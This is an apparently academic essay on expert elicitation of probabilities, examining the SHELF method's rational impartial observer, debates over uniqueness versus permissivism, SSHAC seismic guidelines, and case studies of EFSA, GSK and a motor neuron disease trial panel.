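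*In defence of subjectivity*, by Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, argues that a forensic expert should give only the likelihood ratio of the technical findings, and that the court should supply the prior odds from the rest of the case. The court can then change its prior without calling the expert back. Hartley describes a similar proposal by Kaplan for expert panels, in which the experts agree on a single body of evidence and then pass it through Bayes' theorem one item at a time. Hartley suspects that agreeing on every item could be even harder than agreeing on a final distribution.

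That difficulty is real, because much of what a panel knows is experience that doesn't divide neatly into items. A SHELF group could take a less ambitious step and record the probability the observer would have given from general background alone, such as how often similar claims turn out to be true. The figure would be rough, since experts who have already read the dossier might find it hard to set its contents aside. A later reader could still use it to see whether the panel's evidence had raised or lowered the probability.

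### Roussos on deferring to experts

Roussos doubts that real policymakers can be supra-Bayesians. He imagines someone in London who opens a weather app and sees, to their complete surprise, a 30% chance of a hurricane on Thursday. He raises four objections to the supra-Bayesian account of how this person should respond.

One problem is the mental effort required, because the model needs a probability for every report that any expert might make on any subject. Even if four experts could answer only in multiples of 10%, they could give 14,641 different combinations of answers. The decision-maker would need a probability for each combination if the claim is true and another if it is false. A Bayesian can reply that people catch balls without doing trigonometry, and that a rational person may likewise reach the right beliefs without calculating them. Roussos accepts this reply for a theory that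 interprets people's behavior, but he wants guidance that a policymaker can follow, and a procedure that nobody can carry out doesn't provide it.

Roussos also objects that people often have no prior to update. The Londoner had never thought about hurricanes in London, let alone about the chance that an app would report exactly 30%. Even if the Londoner did have a prior, Roussos asks why it should count, given how little they know about hurricanes.

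Roussos's remaining objection is that the model gives too little weight to the expert's number. The 30% affects the posterior only through the person's own likelihoods, and Bayes' theorem doesn't guarantee a result near 30%. Bayesians see this as a strength, because it lets the person adjust for alarmists and liars. Roussos agrees that this matters when the expert's competence is in question. When it isn't, he thinks the expert has supplied a number "that our credence ought to be close to".

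These last two objections, about ignorant priors and the reported number, apply to the case Roussos has in mind, in which a novice faces an expert whose competence nobody doubts. They are much weaker against the decision-maker with the confidential test result, who knows something the panel does not. The objection about effort is also weaker when a statistician can reduce the task to 14 numbers, as Roussos partly acknowledges by citing work on such simplifications.

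Roussos's alternative is deference, adopting the expert's probability as one's own. Bayesians usually build deference into the prior by requiring that a person's probability for a claim, given that the expert reports x, be x. Roussos notes that Lindley found cases where the supra-Bayesian calculation reduces to this. But a person who defers this way still needs a prior for every possible report, so he treats the report as a direct constraint on the posterior. The Londoner sets the probability of a hurricane to 30% and adjusts other beliefs to fit.

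Roussos models this on a rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Suppose the Londoner thinks a Thursday flight has a 90% chance of cancellation if there is a hurricane and 10% if there isn't. With a 30% chance of a hurricane, the new probability of cancellation is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. He extends the approach to experts who report conditional probabilities, and to claims the listener had never considered.

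Deference fails when experts disagree, because nobody can adopt both 30% and 60% as their probability for the same event. Roussos concludes that no model of this type can resolve disagreement. His doctoral thesis, *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty* (2020), imagines a policymaker called Ade who must decide whether to strengthen London's flood defences. Ade asks ten experts whether the Thames will rise by more than 50 centimetres, and their answers range from unlikely to very likely. Ade knows too little about the science to judge between them.

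The observer could help Ade because the panel would give him a single distribution to defer to. Roussos's account allows this, since he says a formal procedure may combine the advice before the policymaker defers to it. But he is skeptical of quick consensus methods, which he thinks can force agreement. Ade would also need a different reason to defer. Roussos defends deferring to an expert by treating the expert as calibrated, so that events to which the expert gives 30% happen about 30% of the time. The observer is fictional and has no track record, so Ade would have to rely on the record of similar panels.

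### French, Phillips and the model scientist

French (2024) now argues, in *Whose Judgement?*, that the right person to ask may depend on whether the purpose is statistical, risk or decision analysis, and that one model may combine several people's judgements. He also wants the people who own the problem to hear about the uncertainties that the numbers leave out. Phillips (2024) responded in the same issue of *Decision Analysis* with *Comment on “Whose Judgement?”*, citing work on group relations in organisations and on nuclear risk management in the UK. French followed with a short *Reply*.

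In *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction*, French (2025) develops his view for scientific research, describing a Bayesian analysis as an argument by analogy, an idea he takes from Glenn Shafer. The statistician constructs an idealised "model scientist" and works out what this scientist should infer from the data. The real scientists then compare the result with everything else they know and decide for themselves what to conclude.

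The model scientist's prior can come from the research team, from the literature, or from an attempt to represent ignorance. French says that teams do not commonly use their own beliefs, which may be biased because the team hopes for an impressive result. The prior may therefore belong to none of the scientists, and may mix several real and imaginary perspectives.

Like the observer, the model scientist is fictional and lets an analyst avoid using the beliefs of someone with a stake in the answer. But the statistician has to write down the model scientist's prior to run the analysis, so a reader can replace it and see what changes, whereas a SHELF group states only the observer's conclusion.

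### Stand-in or testimony?

A decision-maker can adopt the observer's distribution as her own, or she can treat it as testimony from a panel whose reliability she still has to assess. O'Hagan encourages the first approach when he claims that people want the observer's view whenever they consult several experts.

The two can differ when the decision-maker knows something about the panel itself. Suppose a drug company's panels have given many past trials a 70% chance of success, and only half of those trials succeeded. If a panel gives the next trial a 70% chance, a manager who knows this record and has no other relevant information should give it 50%. The observer could make the same correction, but only if somebody tells the panel about the record. The manager may also know that one of the experts has been badly wrong on every earlier project. She can ignore him, but under SHELF's briefing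 the observer finds some merit in his opinion.

For a Bayesian, the testimony reading is correct in general. A decision-maker is right to adopt the distribution unchanged when they have no separate evidence, accept the observer's starting point, and have no reason to think that panels like this one err in a particular direction. Many decision-makers nearly meet these conditions. An analyst who needs growth rates for twenty kinds of bacteria in a risk model is unlikely to know anything that the microbiologists missed, and a full supra-Bayesian analysis would take a lot of work and change the answer only slightly. A decision-maker with confidential data, or with a long record of the panel's earlier forecasts, should not adopt the observer's distribution unchanged.

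How far to move from that figure depends on how accurate SHELF panels generally are, and there is little evidence on this. Hartley cites a 2020 comparison by Williams and colleagues in which SHELF did better than Cooke's method, but considers the data set too small for a general conclusion.

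## Would two rational impartial observers agree?

A reader has good reason to keep a prior that differs from the observer's only if two rational people can start from different priors. Whether they can also affects whether "the observer's distribution" is a single distribution. If rationality, impartiality and the panel's information together allow only one, a SHELF group is looking for a right answer. If they allow several, there are several possible observers, and the group has to choose one before it can say what that observer believes.

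### Two observers, one body of evidence

Suppose a panel considers whether a new food additive causes a particular allergy, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10. One observer starts from the record of all additives, of which 1 in 100 caused such an allergy. A second starts from a much smaller group of chemically similar additives, of which 1 in 10 did. After the evidence, the first observer moves from odds of 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%, and the second from 1:9 to 10:9, or about 53%.

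The two observers know both records and have heard the whole discussion. Neither has a stake in the answer or a favorite among the experts, and both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly. They disagree only about which record is the better guide.

Enough further evidence would bring them together, but a moderate amount drives them apart:

| Likelihood ratio of the panel's evidence | Observer with a 1% prior | Observer with a 10% prior |
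|---|---|---|
| 1 (uninformative) | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9% | 53% |
| 100 | 50% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99% |

The observers are more than 40 percentage points apart in the two middle rows and only 8 points apart in the last. Clients turn to elicitation when hard data are scarce, so their situation is more likely to resemble the middle rows than the last.

Perhaps a fully rational observer would combine the two records in one correct way, giving weight to the first for its size and to the second for its similarity. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief, disagree about whether there is always exactly one.

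### The case for one rational answer

Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any claim, and so only one probability. Permissivism is the view that the evidence may permit several. Richard Feldman introduced the uniqueness thesis, and Roger White defended it in his 2005 paper *Epistemic Permissiveness*. Titelbaum and Kopec defend permissivism in *Plausible Permissivism*, but they quote White's case at length.

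White's best argument is that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. He imagines that students at MIT and Berkeley learn different standards for judging evidence, which lead them to opposite conclusions about some claim from the same evidence. A prospective student already has all the evidence and wants to know whether the claim is true. If both sets of standards are rational, the student might as well choose between the universities by their weather, or skip the degree and adopt one of the beliefs now. White thinks it would be absurd to form a belief this way, and that years of study would not make it any less arbitrary.

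White values following the evidence because doing so usually leads to true beliefs. If the evidence permits opposite conclusions, he expects inquirers to split about evenly, so about half of them will be wrong.

Feldman's challenge applies more directly to SHELF. He argues that after a full discussion, people know about each other's starting points, and then "you need a reason to prefer one over the other." The observer has by definition heard such a discussion, so in the additive example each observer should be able to explain why one record is a better guide than the other. If neither can, it is hard to see why either should keep their original view.

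### The case for several

Titelbaum and Kopec reply that evidence usually supports a claim only relative to a person's standards for interpreting it, although everybody has to agree if the evidence logically entails or refutes the claim. A Bayesian can represent someone's standards as a prior that the person held before having any evidence, which determines how they would respond to whatever they learned. Uniqueness then requires that only one such prior be rational.

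Titelbaum doubts that there is a single correct rule for judging what evidence supports. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, and a rule that prefers the first claim must already favor the word "green". People could not learn from observation which words to favor, because they would have to know this before their observations could support anything. Titelbaum would rather give up the single correct rule than suppose that people know such things without any evidence, or that they cannot tell what their evidence supports.

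Kopec's own view is extreme, since it allows any prior that obeys the laws of probability, including absurd ones. His reasons for permissivism don't commit him to this, and a moderate position is available. In 1956 Patrick Suppes described a man who had bought grapes at a shop fifteen times and never found them rotten. Suppes thought it unreasonable for this man to start with a two-thirds probability that the next grapes would be rotten, but he was not prepared to say which probability was best. Similarly, the additive panel can dismiss a prior of 90% as silly and still have no way to choose between 1% and 10%.

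On arbitrariness, Titelbaum and Kopec point out that accidents also determine what evidence people have. They imagine a student choosing between two colleges. Both present only true evidence about evolution, but one selects evidence that would persuade a rational student to believe in it and the other selects evidence against it. The student's belief depends on which college they choose, yet nobody concludes that they were wrong to follow their evidence. White could answer that most evidence points towards the truth. Titelbaum and Kopec respond that, on everyday questions, most rational standards may too, and that several may be about equally reliable. Brueckner and Bundy (2012), in *On “Epistemic Permissiveness”*, also conclude that White's arguments fail.

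The claim about reliability is weaker for the questions that go to expert panels. Titelbaum and Kopec suggest that natural and cultural selection may have made people's everyday standards reliable. For example, people seem to interpret what they see as if light comes from above, which it usually does. No similar process has tested anyone's standards for judging a new additive or the rate of chronic illness in twenty years. So we don't know how reliable the permitted standards are for such questions, though this doesn't show that only one standard is rational.

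### An observer who knows about both standards

Titelbaum and Kopec also retell White's story with three students. Roger has studied at MIT and Mike at Berkeley, and neither knows that the other university teaches different standards. Susanna is still choosing between the two universities and knows about both sets of standards. She has more evidence than Roger or Mike, so a permissivist can consistently hold that Roger and Mike are both rational while Susanna should suspend judgement.

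Like Susanna, the rational impartial observer has listened to experts with different standards explain themselves. Even a philosopher who allows the experts to disagree might therefore require every observer to be neutral between them. But suspending judgement doesn't determine a number. Given 9% and 53%, an observer who averages the probabilities gets 31%, while one who takes the geometric mean of the odds gets 25%. Observers could also be neutral between the two records instead of the conclusions, which gives further answers.

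Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, gives another argument that favors the middle. It raises a problem specific to permissivism about how a person's beliefs relate to their beliefs about what is rational. Someone may think that a range of probabilities is permissible without being sure where it ends. A probability at the edge might then be irrational, while one well inside the range is safe, so it seems irrational to stay at the edge. Moving away from the edge would bring the two observers closer together, but the argument doesn't identify where they should meet.

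SHELF does not need philosophers to settle the dispute. Titelbaum and Kopec note that evidence might justify a probability of exactly 0.7 even though nobody can be expected to work it out that precisely. The additive panel has a much larger problem, because it has no procedure for finding the one correct prior, if there is one. Two careful panels with the same dossier and arguments could easily report different distributions, and no one could show which was correct. In practice, a SHELF group describes one rational impartial observer out of possibly several.

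### What "might reasonably believe" concedes

O'Hagan's use of *might* already allows for several observers. This makes his version easier to defend than those that say *would*, but it also has a drawback.

A client who receives 9% from one panel and 53% from another cannot conclude that either panel made a mistake, because both may have correctly reported what a rational impartial observer might believe. The observer's rationality also cannot explain why a panel chose its number, because the other reasonable numbers were equally rational. The choice may reflect the experts' own priors, the values the facilitator asked about, or which proposal came first.

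The concession also weakens O'Hagan's case against pooling. The linear pool of 9% and 53% is 31%, which is what an observer with a prior of 4.3% would believe after seeing the panel's evidence. If priors of 1% and 10% are both reasonable, 4.3% presumably is too, so a possible observer could also hold the average. This argument doesn't justify every average, because nobody who understood why Laura and Ray agreed on 9% for the interest-rate question could reasonably share that figure.

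Subjective Bayesians let different people start from different priors, but they expect each person to stick to one. A group should likewise imagine the same observer for every quantity. If it imagines a trusting observer for one quantity and a skeptical one for the next, the two distributions may not fit together as the beliefs of any single person, and a risk model that combines them would then not represent even an imagined observer's beliefs. A group could also report the lowest and highest probabilities it thinks an observer might reasonably hold, so that the client could check whether both lead to the same decision.

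### The "informed technical community"

For earthquakes, American nuclear regulators used a different fiction, a hypothetical community of experts rather than a single observer. To estimate how strongly the ground might shake at a nuclear site, analysts depend on experts who disagree about where earthquakes will occur and how much shaking they will cause. The seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) spent four years studying how to use such experts. Its guidelines, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), set the same goal for every study, large or small. The experts should represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the views that the larger informed technical community would have if it conducted the study itself.

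An "informed" expert here meant one who had full access to the project's database and had taken part in the whole interactive process. Most of the technical community had done neither, so the experts had to imagine what their colleagues would think if they had. Like SHELF's observer, these imagined colleagues had seen the evidence and heard the arguments.

Because the community had many members, they could rationally disagree. One informed seismologist might favor 9% and another 53%, and the "range" was meant to cover both. An observer is one person and has to turn such a disagreement into a single set of beliefs.

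The phrase lasted for more than a decade, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) still used it in 2009 when reviewing experience with the guidelines. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed it in *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Studies* (2012). According to the NRC, people often ignored the word "informed" or took it to mean only that somebody was an expert in the field. Some therefore thought the experts' job was to poll the wider community.

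The NRC replaced the community's views with the center, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations". It also renamed the "community distribution" an "integrated distribution", so that nobody would mistake it for the result of a poll. Experts first evaluate the data, models and methods that the wider community has proposed, then integrate them into a distribution. The NRC presented the new wording as a clearer statement of the original aim, and it still considers the wider community's viewpoints vital to the evaluation. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) is the current guidance. It replaces the earlier documents for future studies, though they remain valid, and it keeps the 2012 wording as the core objective at every level of study.

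The NRC's stated reason for rejecting fictional people was that practitioners misunderstood them, not a philosophical objection. The new wording, however, openly allows several interpretations to be defensible at once, which is close to permissivism, but it does not set a weight for each. If 9% and 53% are both defensible, equal weights give 31%, while weights of three to one in favor of the lower figure give 20%. The experts still have to choose the weights, as a SHELF group has to choose an observer.

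### Why a poll would not be enough

Magnus (2013), in *What Scientists Know Is Not a Function of What Scientists Know*, gives a deeper reason not to settle such questions by poll. "What scientists know" can mean either the opinions of individual scientists or the state of their discipline, and policymakers usually want the second. A scientist can describe both her own opinion and the state of her discipline, but one person's description is not enough when policy depends on the answer. Magnus concludes that no formula can reliably derive the state of a discipline from the opinions of individual scientists.

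A simple majority vote can produce a contradiction. Suppose Alice believes only the first of two claims, Bob believes only the second, and Charles believes both. Majorities accept each claim, but a majority also denies that both are true. To avoid this, Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger proposed polling scientists only on independent pieces of evidence and deducing the rest. Magnus objects that their rule gives an answer even when a field has split into rival camps and so has no collective knowledge. The rule also requires a fixed line between evidence and conclusions, but scientists draw that line in different places. They treat the constancy of the speed of light as a conclusion from experiments in one context and as evidence for a theory in another. Scientific conclusions also rarely follow from the evidence by deduction.

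One could also poll scientists on the inferences, asking whether the evidence is strong enough to justify the conclusion. Magnus mainly argues that the answer depends on values. A strict standard of proof for the additive will miss some real harms, while a lax one will condemn some harmless products, and the right balance depends on how bad each mistake would be. He calls this the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, after the philosophers William James, Richard Rudner and Heather Douglas. A poll would build the scientists' unstated values into the result. Magnus thinks that in a democracy the values of the people affected should count too, so he favors discussions in which those people help decide how much each kind of error matters, but not what the facts are.

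The standard reply is that scientists should state probabilities and leave policymakers to weigh the consequences of error, roughly as SHELF does. Magnus answers that stating a confidence level also involves a trade-off, because a scientist can avoid error by giving an interval so wide that it is almost uninformative. This is not very convincing against SHELF, because an expert who widens the quartiles for safety will fail the betting test, as they will no longer think the true value equally likely to fall inside or outside them.

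Magnus gives a better example, climate models, which he takes from Biddle and Winsberg. The models' results depend on the order in which scientists added the parts, for instance whether they modelled the oceans before the ice, and that order reflects what they once thought important. Those priorities therefore affect the probabilities of any panel that relies on the models. The panel can't remove their influence by betting carefully, because nobody knows what the models would have shown if scientists had built them differently. Even an observer with no stake in the answer would depend on evidence shaped by other people's priorities.

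Magnus's argument supports SHELF's use of discussion instead of a formula. It gives less support to the rational impartial observer, who hears only from the experts and not from the people their mistakes would harm.

### Does a SHELF group believe its distribution?

Magnus takes no position on whether a community can literally believe anything. Many philosophers think that only individuals can, while Lynn Hankinson Nelson holds that the real knowers are communities. O'Hagan doubts that an elicitation group has beliefs of its own, but the distinction between belief and acceptance helps describe what the group does when it agrees on a distribution.

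To believe a claim is to think it is true. People generally can't do this at will, and a deadline or a wish to be polite is no reason to think something true. To accept a claim is to adopt it as a premise for some purpose, which people can do deliberately and for practical reasons. A defence lawyer can accept in court that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. A group accepts a claim jointly when its members agree to let it stand as the group's position, even if none of them believes it. Some philosophers think group belief is just such an agreement. Others think a group believes something only if its members do.

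Bets show whether a SHELF expert believes the group's probability or only accepts it. Suppose she privately gives an event a probability of 40%, and the group agrees that the observer would give it 20%. Somebody offers her a ticket for £20 that pays £100 if the event happens. The ticket is worth exactly £20 at a probability of 20%, but she thinks it is worth £40 and would gladly buy it, so she has accepted 20% as the group's answer without believing it.

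She may still sincerely believe that a rational and impartial listener could reasonably arrive at 20%. O'Hagan seems to have this in mind in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* when he writes that groups agree on a distribution they "believe represents a rational impartial view of their combined knowledge". A SHELF group that works as intended therefore accepts a distribution for the uncertain quantity and believes that a rational impartial observer could reasonably hold it.

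An expert who thinks that 20% and 30% are equally reasonable cannot sincerely say that a rational impartial observer *would* choose 20%. She can say that the observer *might*, but she could say the same of 30%, so her belief doesn't explain why the group chose 20%. The group may have had practical reasons for choosing one reasonable figure over another. For example, it may have chosen a high estimate of contamination because an underestimate would be dangerous. A regulator that didn't know this and added its own safety margin would be allowing for the same danger twice.

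## Do groups judge for the observer, or do they compromise?

If several distributions are reasonable, a group has to choose one, and it can do that by bargaining. Suppose a facilitator asks five experts what probability a rational impartial observer would give to some event. One expert wants 15%, another wants 35%, and somebody proposes 25%. Nobody objects, because an observer might reasonably hold 25%. The facilitator then records 25% as the observer's probability, although the group reached it by bargaining.

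A middle figure does not prove that the group compromised, since the arguments may support it. The group is judging rather than compromising if its members' reasons affect the answer. In the earlier example of two experts who both said 50%, the observer's probability was 90% if their evidence was independent and 50% if they had read the same study. A group that judges for the observer would give different answers in those two cases, while a group that bargains over its members' numbers would say 50% both times because the numbers are the same.

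Nobody can apply this test directly to a real workshop, because a workshop has only one set of reasons. But the protocol's safeguards catch some kinds of bargaining, and the records of past groups provide some evidence of whether they compromised.

### What the safeguards can detect

SHELF guards against haggling mainly by asking a different type of question in the group round than in the private round. When the facilitator asked EFSA's invented panel for the observer's median, 275 was an obvious compromise. If the facilitator had instead asked for the probability of contamination above 600, the experts would have had no private answers to compromise between.

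The change makes haggling harder but doesn't prevent it. An expert whose private upper quartile was 600 has already given a 25% probability to anything higher and can still push the group towards 25%. The change also gives the facilitator some influence over the answer. As O'Hagan explains in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the facilitator chooses the lowest and highest of the three values by guessing where the group will put 20% to 30% of the probability beyond each. O'Hagan thinks these values are unlikely to act as anchors, because the experts have heard so many numbers by then.

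Another bias O'Hagan describes may matter more. People who divide probability among categories tend to spread it too evenly. He asked participants on one of his courses how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who saw a single bottom category, fewer than 60 medals, gave it 7.7% on average. Those who saw that range split into two categories gave them a total of 10.4%. The sample was small, and he doesn't claim it proves the effect. But a SHELF facilitator's three values divide the range into four parts, and a tired group with the same tendency would put about 25% in each, close to what the facilitator expected.

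The facilitator also challenges the group's answers on the observer's behalf. Somebody who supplies no subject knowledge can notice that the group has no reason for a figure, but will find it harder to notice that a reason is bad. O'Hagan's article requires an experienced facilitator, whereas according to the SHELF website, an untrained one should be able to run a competent elicitation by reading the documents and following them carefully. The stricter requirement seems right here, because it takes practice to notice that a group has stopped arguing because its members are tired.

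The most informative check compares the group's uncertainty with the spread of private opinions. Suppose two experts give bell-shaped distributions for some quantity, one centred on 10 and the other on 20, each with a standard deviation of 4. The group could then arrive at several different distributions:

| How the group reaches its distribution | Centre | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| It finds that the first expert's argument refutes the second's | 10 | 4 |
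| It cannot tell which expert is right, so it averages their distributions | 15 | 6.4 |
| It finds that their evidence is independent and equally good, so it combines it | 15 | 2.8 |
| It splits the difference between the medians and keeps the usual spread | 15 | 4 |

An observer who can't choose between the experts should be less certain than either of them. The observer's variance is each expert's own 16 plus 25 for the squared distance from each expert's centre to the midpoint, which gives a standard deviation of 6.4. An observer who combines two independent bodies of evidence should be more certain than either expert, with a variance of 8 and a standard deviation of 2.8. A group that settles on the midpoint and keeps its members' standard deviation of 4 has probably done neither. Some mixture of reasons might lead to that figure, but the group should be able to explain what those reasons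 are.

The facilitator can learn very little from the centre alone, because three of the four groups end up at 15, but can learn more from the spread. Every group except the one that averaged is more certain than the private opinions taken together, so the facilitator should ask each of them why. Only the group that haggled will be unable to answer, since the others refuted an argument or combined separate evidence.

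These safeguards do not cover trades between quantities. An expert might concede on one quantity in return for getting their way on the next. SHELF has a separate form for each quantity, so every form would look normal.

### The Horizon 2035 workshop

O'Hagan describes in detail a SHELF workshop held in July 2014 for the Horizon 2035 project, on future rates of long-term health conditions. The five experts were a statistician who modelled chronic disease, a director of public health, an NHS official responsible for allied health professions, a health policy analyst and an epidemiologist. They spent the morning on training, a practice exercise and a review of the evidence. They began judging rates for the over-85s at 14:15 and also had to judge two younger age groups that day.

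Each expert privately gave a plausible range, a median and quartiles. O'Hagan reports that these initial opinions varied widely, but he closed the discussion relatively quickly. He then asked instead for the observer's probabilities at three values he had chosen. The group gave a 20% probability to a rise of more than 4%, which is at the bottom of the 20% to 30% range that a facilitator aims for at the highest value.

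The software first fitted a Student-t curve to the three probabilities, but the group rejected it because it was symmetrical and their judgements were not. They accepted a lognormal curve, which has a longer tail on the right, shifted to start at −2%. O'Hagan pointed out that this curve gave no probability to a fall of more than 2%, but the experts thought the observer could ignore that possibility. The curve had only two adjustable parameters, so it could not match all three of the group's probabilities exactly.

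The group's 20% was almost certainly below the average of the private judgements, so the members do not seem to have compromised on the average. They moved towards the one member who had thought a large rise less likely than the others did. That expert may have had the best argument, in which case the group did what an observer would do. But the expert may just have been the most persistent, or the discussion may have made everyone too confident that a large rise would not happen.

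The record does not include the experts' reasons for keeping the 20%, which would have been the best evidence of whether the group had judged or given in. O'Hagan also changed some details of the workshop for publication to illustrate his ideas more clearly, so the published numbers are weak evidence of what the group did.

### Two food-safety panels

EFSA's panels have used procedures that look more like negotiation. In *Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides*, Anastassiadou, Choi and colleagues (2021) assessed pesticides that block an enzyme the nervous system needs. They used the margin of exposure, which is a toxicological reference dose divided by people's estimated intake. Regulators wanted this margin to be at least 100 even for the most exposed consumers. Six toxicologists and six exposure experts identified 35 sources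 of uncertainty and judged how far each might shift the margin for Italian adults, the population with the lowest estimated margin, and then judged the combined effect. The experts rated rival distributions over several rounds, and the facilitator added one that lay between the others.

Middle curves tend to win when experts rate the options. Suppose six experts rate one curve 9 out of 10 and its rival 3, while the other six do the reverse. Both curves average 6. If the facilitator adds a curve halfway between them and everybody rates it 7, it wins, although nobody thinks it is the best. An observer who could not decide between the two camps might also choose a middle curve. But the ratings would look the same if the experts only wanted a curve they could all tolerate. The middle curve also came from the facilitator, whose role excludes subject knowledge. Several rounds of rating at least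 give experts a chance to explain their low ratings.

Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues (2021) faced a different problem in *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards by standard and/or alternative processing*: they had many questions to answer. Eight experts had to judge whether various treatments would make animal by-products safe enough to use in fertiliser, across 52 combinations of material, treatment and organism. For each combination, each expert privately gave a range for the probability that the treatment would nearly always kill enough of the organism. The group started its discussion from a range based on the mean of the experts' medians, then agreed on a consensus range.

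EFSA tells such panels that the consensus is not an average of their judgements, but this discussion began with an average. O'Hagan's census experiment, in which people who saw a higher number first gave higher probabilities, suggests that a starting figure can keep a group close to it. Time pressure adds to this, because 52 combinations at ten minutes each take nearly nine hours. A panel will probably accept the starting range unless somebody objects strongly. This is a sensible way to save time for the difficult cases, but it makes silence hard to interpret, because an expert who says nothing may think the observer would hold that range or may just want to move on.

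Experts who give ranges can also compromise by widening them. The panel was 10% to 66% certain that one chemical treatment of hides would destroy enough roundworm eggs. Two experts who privately favored 15% and 60% could both accept that range without changing their minds. Its width may reflect how little the experts knew, or it may be the narrowest range that nobody objected to.

A later panel on animal by-products clearly did follow an argument. In *Assessment on the efficacy of methods 2 to 5 and method 7*, a statistical model gave one heat treatment a 6.6% probability of achieving a hundred-thousandfold reduction in bacterial spores, but the experts were 66% to 100% certain that it would. The model used data on these spores only up to 105°C and did not extrapolate to the treatment's higher temperatures, so it probably underestimated the effect. The experts had a good reason to depart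 so far from the model's estimate, although doing so is easier than overruling a colleague.

### Groups that failed to agree

O'Hagan reports that his groups have always agreed once they took the observer's perspective. This is weak evidence that they were judging for the observer, because groups that compromise also agree. If both kinds of group nearly always agree, agreement does not help to tell them apart.

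His report is also informal, and he doesn't state how many groups he means. He has a professional interest in the method too. In *Consultancy in elicitation*, O'Hagan offers training in elicitation and names GSK among the companies that routinely use SHELF after training for key staff. His report may still be true, but the experience of other facilitators deserves more weight.

At GSK, Dallow and colleagues found that some groups could not agree on the observer's distribution. Either the experts could not put their own beliefs aside, or they had what the statisticians considered fundamental and valid differences of opinion. Several factors may explain the contrast with O'Hagan's groups. He advises against inviting people with immovable opinions, while GSK often needs the few physicians who treat a disease. He helped to design the method and has unusual experience of running it. He also asks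 what the observer *might* believe, which is easier to agree on than GSK's question of what the observer *would* determine.

In one of GSK's failures, the experts were judging how many patients with a rare disease would have a flare-up while taking a placebo in a planned trial. To enter the trial, patients needed at least two flare-ups in the past year and a stable dose of their usual medicine for the past four weeks. One outside physician suspected that doctors eager to enrol their patients would temporarily reduce the medicine to cause the required flare-ups, then restore it before the trial began. The trial would then fill with stable patients who were unlikely to flare up again. Another outside physician expected properly trained doctors to enrol the intended patients. The remaining experts thought the problem was real but less serious than the first physician feared.

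After a long discussion, everyone except the second physician agreed on one distribution, and the facilitators recorded the second physician's separately. GSK's investment board then saw the trial's chance of success under each assumption. The team also rewrote the entry criteria to make the manipulation less likely. A compromise figure could have hidden a problem that the company was able to fix.

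This failure makes GSK's successes more convincing. GSK let its groups end with two distributions, so a group that agreed on a single distribution had at least turned down an acceptable alternative. O'Hagan doesn't mention whether his groups knew they could stop without agreeing.

Another GSK panel seemed just as divided over how patients would respond to standard treatment. Two experts strongly believed that patients would respond, and two strongly believed that they wouldn't. But the optimists were thinking of newly diagnosed patients they saw in primary care, while the pessimists were thinking of patients at specialist centres for whom that treatment had already failed. The facilitator explained that the trial was for the more severe patients, and the panel agreed. A compromise would have averaged the answers to two different questions. The panel avoided this by finding out why its members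 disagreed, which it could have done without imagining an observer.

GSK also has a shortcut for cases where the experts' private distributions largely overlap. The facilitators may show the experts the simple average and ask whether an independent observer might believe it. Most experts would probably say yes, since the average looks much like their own view. The choice of method makes little difference to the result in these cases, but asking a divided group the same leading question would be a serious mistake.

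Hiding who is speaking can reduce social pressure. An elicitation of long-term survival after CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment made from a patient's own modified immune cells, used an anonymous web chat for the discussion. Experts who don't know which comments come from the most senior person have less reason to defer to that person. But they can compromise as easily in a chat as in a room. Anonymity also removes information that the observer would want, such as which speaker has treated these patients.

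### The motor neuron disease trial

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, compared a SHELF group's answers with the results of pooling formulas for the same questions. In March 2019 they asked three hospital consultants for five probabilities needed to plan a trial of a new test for motor neuron disease, a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles. All three had worked on the test, and two had helped write the funding application. The consultants also answered ten seed questions about how often the disease occurs and how doctors diagnose it. Each first answered alone online. They then met, saw the anonymous individual answers and answered again as a group.

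The researchers compared the group's answers to the seed questions with the private answers, an equal-weight linear pool and a pool with Cooke's performance weights:

| Score | SHELF group | Cooke's weights | Equal weights | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the median (lower is better) | 18.8 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 2,939.8 | 26.9 | 24.7 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 34.9 | 36.3 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 40.2 |
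| Quadratic score (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The group's distributions tended to be narrower than either pool's, which is a warning sign of overconfidence. But the group did best on both the logarithmic and quadratic scores, which penalise confident mistakes. Its extra confidence therefore seems justified on the whole, although ten questions are too few to be sure.

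The group's medians give some support to the view that it compromised. Their errors had a correlation of 0.83 with those of the equal-weight pool, which Williams and colleagues take to suggest that the group chose medians close to the pool's. The correlation with Expert 3's errors was 0.86, and Expert 3's median always lay between the other two experts' medians. Compromise would produce this pattern, but so would following the best arguments, because Expert 3 was also the most accurate of the three. With only ten questions, a correlation of 0.83 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.96.

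Elsewhere, the researchers recorded why the group moved. On two seed questions, every private distribution was too high, and the group came closer to the truth after reconsidering the time period in the question. For two of the trial's own quantities, which concerned how often the standard test detects the disease, the group considered published data on the test and then put more probability on low values than any member had privately, which no average of the members' distributions could do.

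For two other quantities, the group's distribution lay between the private ones. The experts with lower estimates raised them after the third expert explained how the different types of the disease affect the new test, so the result was not simply a compromise.

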